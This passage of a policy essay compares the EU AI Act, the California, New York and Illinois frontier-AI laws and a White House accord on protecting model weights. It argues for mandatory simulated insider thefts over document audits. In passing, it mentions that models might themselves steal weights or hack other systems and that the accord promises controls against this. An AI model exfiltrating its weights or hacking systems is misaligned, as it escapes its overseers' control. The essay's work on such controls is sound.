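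That report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. She said the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with external security recommendations. She did not name the developers that received the request. Some did not receive one because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

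If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or ask a company to take specific measures. For breaches of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 points out that a request doesn't establish a breach.

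For insider security, the Commission will probably have to rely mostly on documents. An evaluation can measure what a model can do, but it won't show whether an employee could copy its weights.

### The American laws and the White House accord

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The requirement is broader than RAND's 2024 report because it covers tampering as well as theft. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to test these protections.

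A company also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes the framework's promises enforceable, but it gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. Promising "We test our insider defences regularly" is legally safer than promising "we stage four thefts a year and publish how many we detect".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three.

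Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until January 2028. According to LegiScan's summary (*IL SB0315*), the framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The law also sets rules for publishing audit results and exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests.

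Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty as $3 million per violation. That figure may apply only to repeat offenders, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists a separate amount for subsequent violations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models and stop them from hacking other systems, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The quoted commitments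 don't mention employees who steal weights or alter prompts, so a company could keep its promise without examining those threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

| Rule | Who is covered | Test or policy | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk; only signatories commit to the Code | Red-teaming and integrity tests, with no set method or frequency | The AI Office receives the Model Report and available outside reviews | 3 percent of annual turnover, for breaches of the Act |
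| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Policy only | The public sees the policy, with some redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Policy only | The public sees the policy | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Policy, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The auditor and the company; the law sets rules for publication | $3 million per violation, according to Particle News |
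| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal checks and an outside assessment, with no set method | A committee of the company's board | None |

### Why an audit can miss a broken control

An audit usually checks whether a control exists and whether records show that people use it. In a security test, someone tries to do what the control should stop or detect. The difference matters especially for controls against insiders, because few people ever trigger them.

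Suppose a lab has the alert that Samwald and colleagues list for copying weights to an unmanaged device. An auditor reads the policy, confirms that the alert rule is switched on and asks for recent alerts, but there are none. This could mean that nobody has copied the weights or that the alert doesn't work, and the auditor can't tell which from the records. The control still passes the audit because it has an owner and the correct settings.

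A tester then copies a decoy file to an unmanaged laptop. The rule triggers an alert, but the alert goes to the mailbox of an engineer who left the company in the spring. The lab has met the audit requirement, even though the control would not have stopped a thief.

Audits are still useful because an auditor can review dozens of controls in the time it takes to simulate one theft, and can check that the lab ran its tests and fixed what failed. Under the Illinois law, how much an auditor can check depends on what the lab has promised in its framework. The auditor can ask for results if the framework commits the lab to a simulated theft every year, but may have little to check if it mentions only "appropriate monitoring".

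The White House accord could lead to more testing than its length suggests, because the outside assessor has to find out whether controls "are operating as intended". A strict assessor would need to test controls such as alerts, but a company could hire one who only reads the policy.

### What makes security rules effective

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) draws on a study of American security rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. It concludes that effective rules need a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

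The White House accord is weakest on enforcement. California can fine companies but has no regular outside check on whether labs follow their published policies. Illinois will add that check in 2028. The EU has a supervisor and large fines, but its testing requirements are so general that a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether the company has met them.

Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the rules' burden to the risk and involving companies in designing them. They outline three systems for AI: mandatory government standards, approval for companies that sell to the federal government, and certification by the industry. A fourth option, voluntary cooperation, could give labs more access to government penetration tests. Of the first three, only the mandatory system uses such tests to check compliance. The other two rely on incident reports, vulnerability scans and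 third-party audits, which probably wouldn't reveal whether a colleague approves a suspicious request.

The researchers expect the mandatory system to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. This is a judgement, since nobody has tried any of these systems on AI labs. They also warn that the older rules are not necessarily best practice, because political compromises shaped them. Nuclear regulators know much more about what happens when security fails, whereas there is little experience of how a stolen AI model could harm society. People who consider that danger small will find strict rules harder to justify.

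### The case for mandatory tests with confidential results

A lab that tests its defences pays for the test and the repairs, and may have to slow its researchers down. A competitor that does neither can make the same public claims about its security. Mitch and colleagues warn that labs may invest less in security if they think their rivals are also investing less. A legal duty to test would make every lab bear the cost of testing.

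Keeping the detailed results confidential would give labs less reason to choose easy tests and would let a regulator compare results across labs. If four of six labs failed to notice a slow transfer of decoy weights, the regulator could warn the other two without naming anyone. It could also publish combined figures, such as how many thefts the labs staged and how many their defenders detected. The public would learn more from these figures than from the British banking reports, which give no detection rates.

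Cost is a reasonable objection, but a weak one for the largest labs. If a yearly test cost $2 million for outside testers and $2 million in staff time, the total would be 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.02 percent for one with $20 billion. Smaller developers could have a simpler duty, as the EU Code already allows. Fixing the weaknesses a test finds could cost much more, but the lab has those weaknesses whether or not it tests for them.

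The danger of leaks is more serious. If a regulator collected every lab's unfixed weaknesses, its own staff could leak or misuse information that would help someone steal from all of the labs. The regulator could reduce this danger by reading the detailed findings at the lab and keeping only a summary. The lab would still have to report a critical weakness promptly, but it could leave out the technical details until the fix was finished.

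The shortage of testers may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Qualified testers already seem scarce for bank tests, and AI labs need testers with rarer skills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, has raised a similar concern about the auditors Illinois will need, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The shortage could also push lawmakers towards audits, because people who can review documents are easier to find than people who can stage a theft on a research cluster.

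Governments could lend labs some of their testers. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing, and CISA's teams already have the basic skills. Labs could also start with their own staff, with an outside observer to check that the test was fair. They could then hire outside testers as more become available.

A modest first requirement could therefore be one simulated theft of decoy weights a year, by a volunteer with ordinary access, and a retest of whatever failed. The EU might not need a new law for this. Its Code already calls for red-teaming and integrity tests, and signatories agree to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance, which could specify a minimum. In the United States, the six companies in the White House accord have promised to meet and establish common standards, and could adopt the same test. According to the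 accord, it may make sense to turn its commitments into law later. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI in early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
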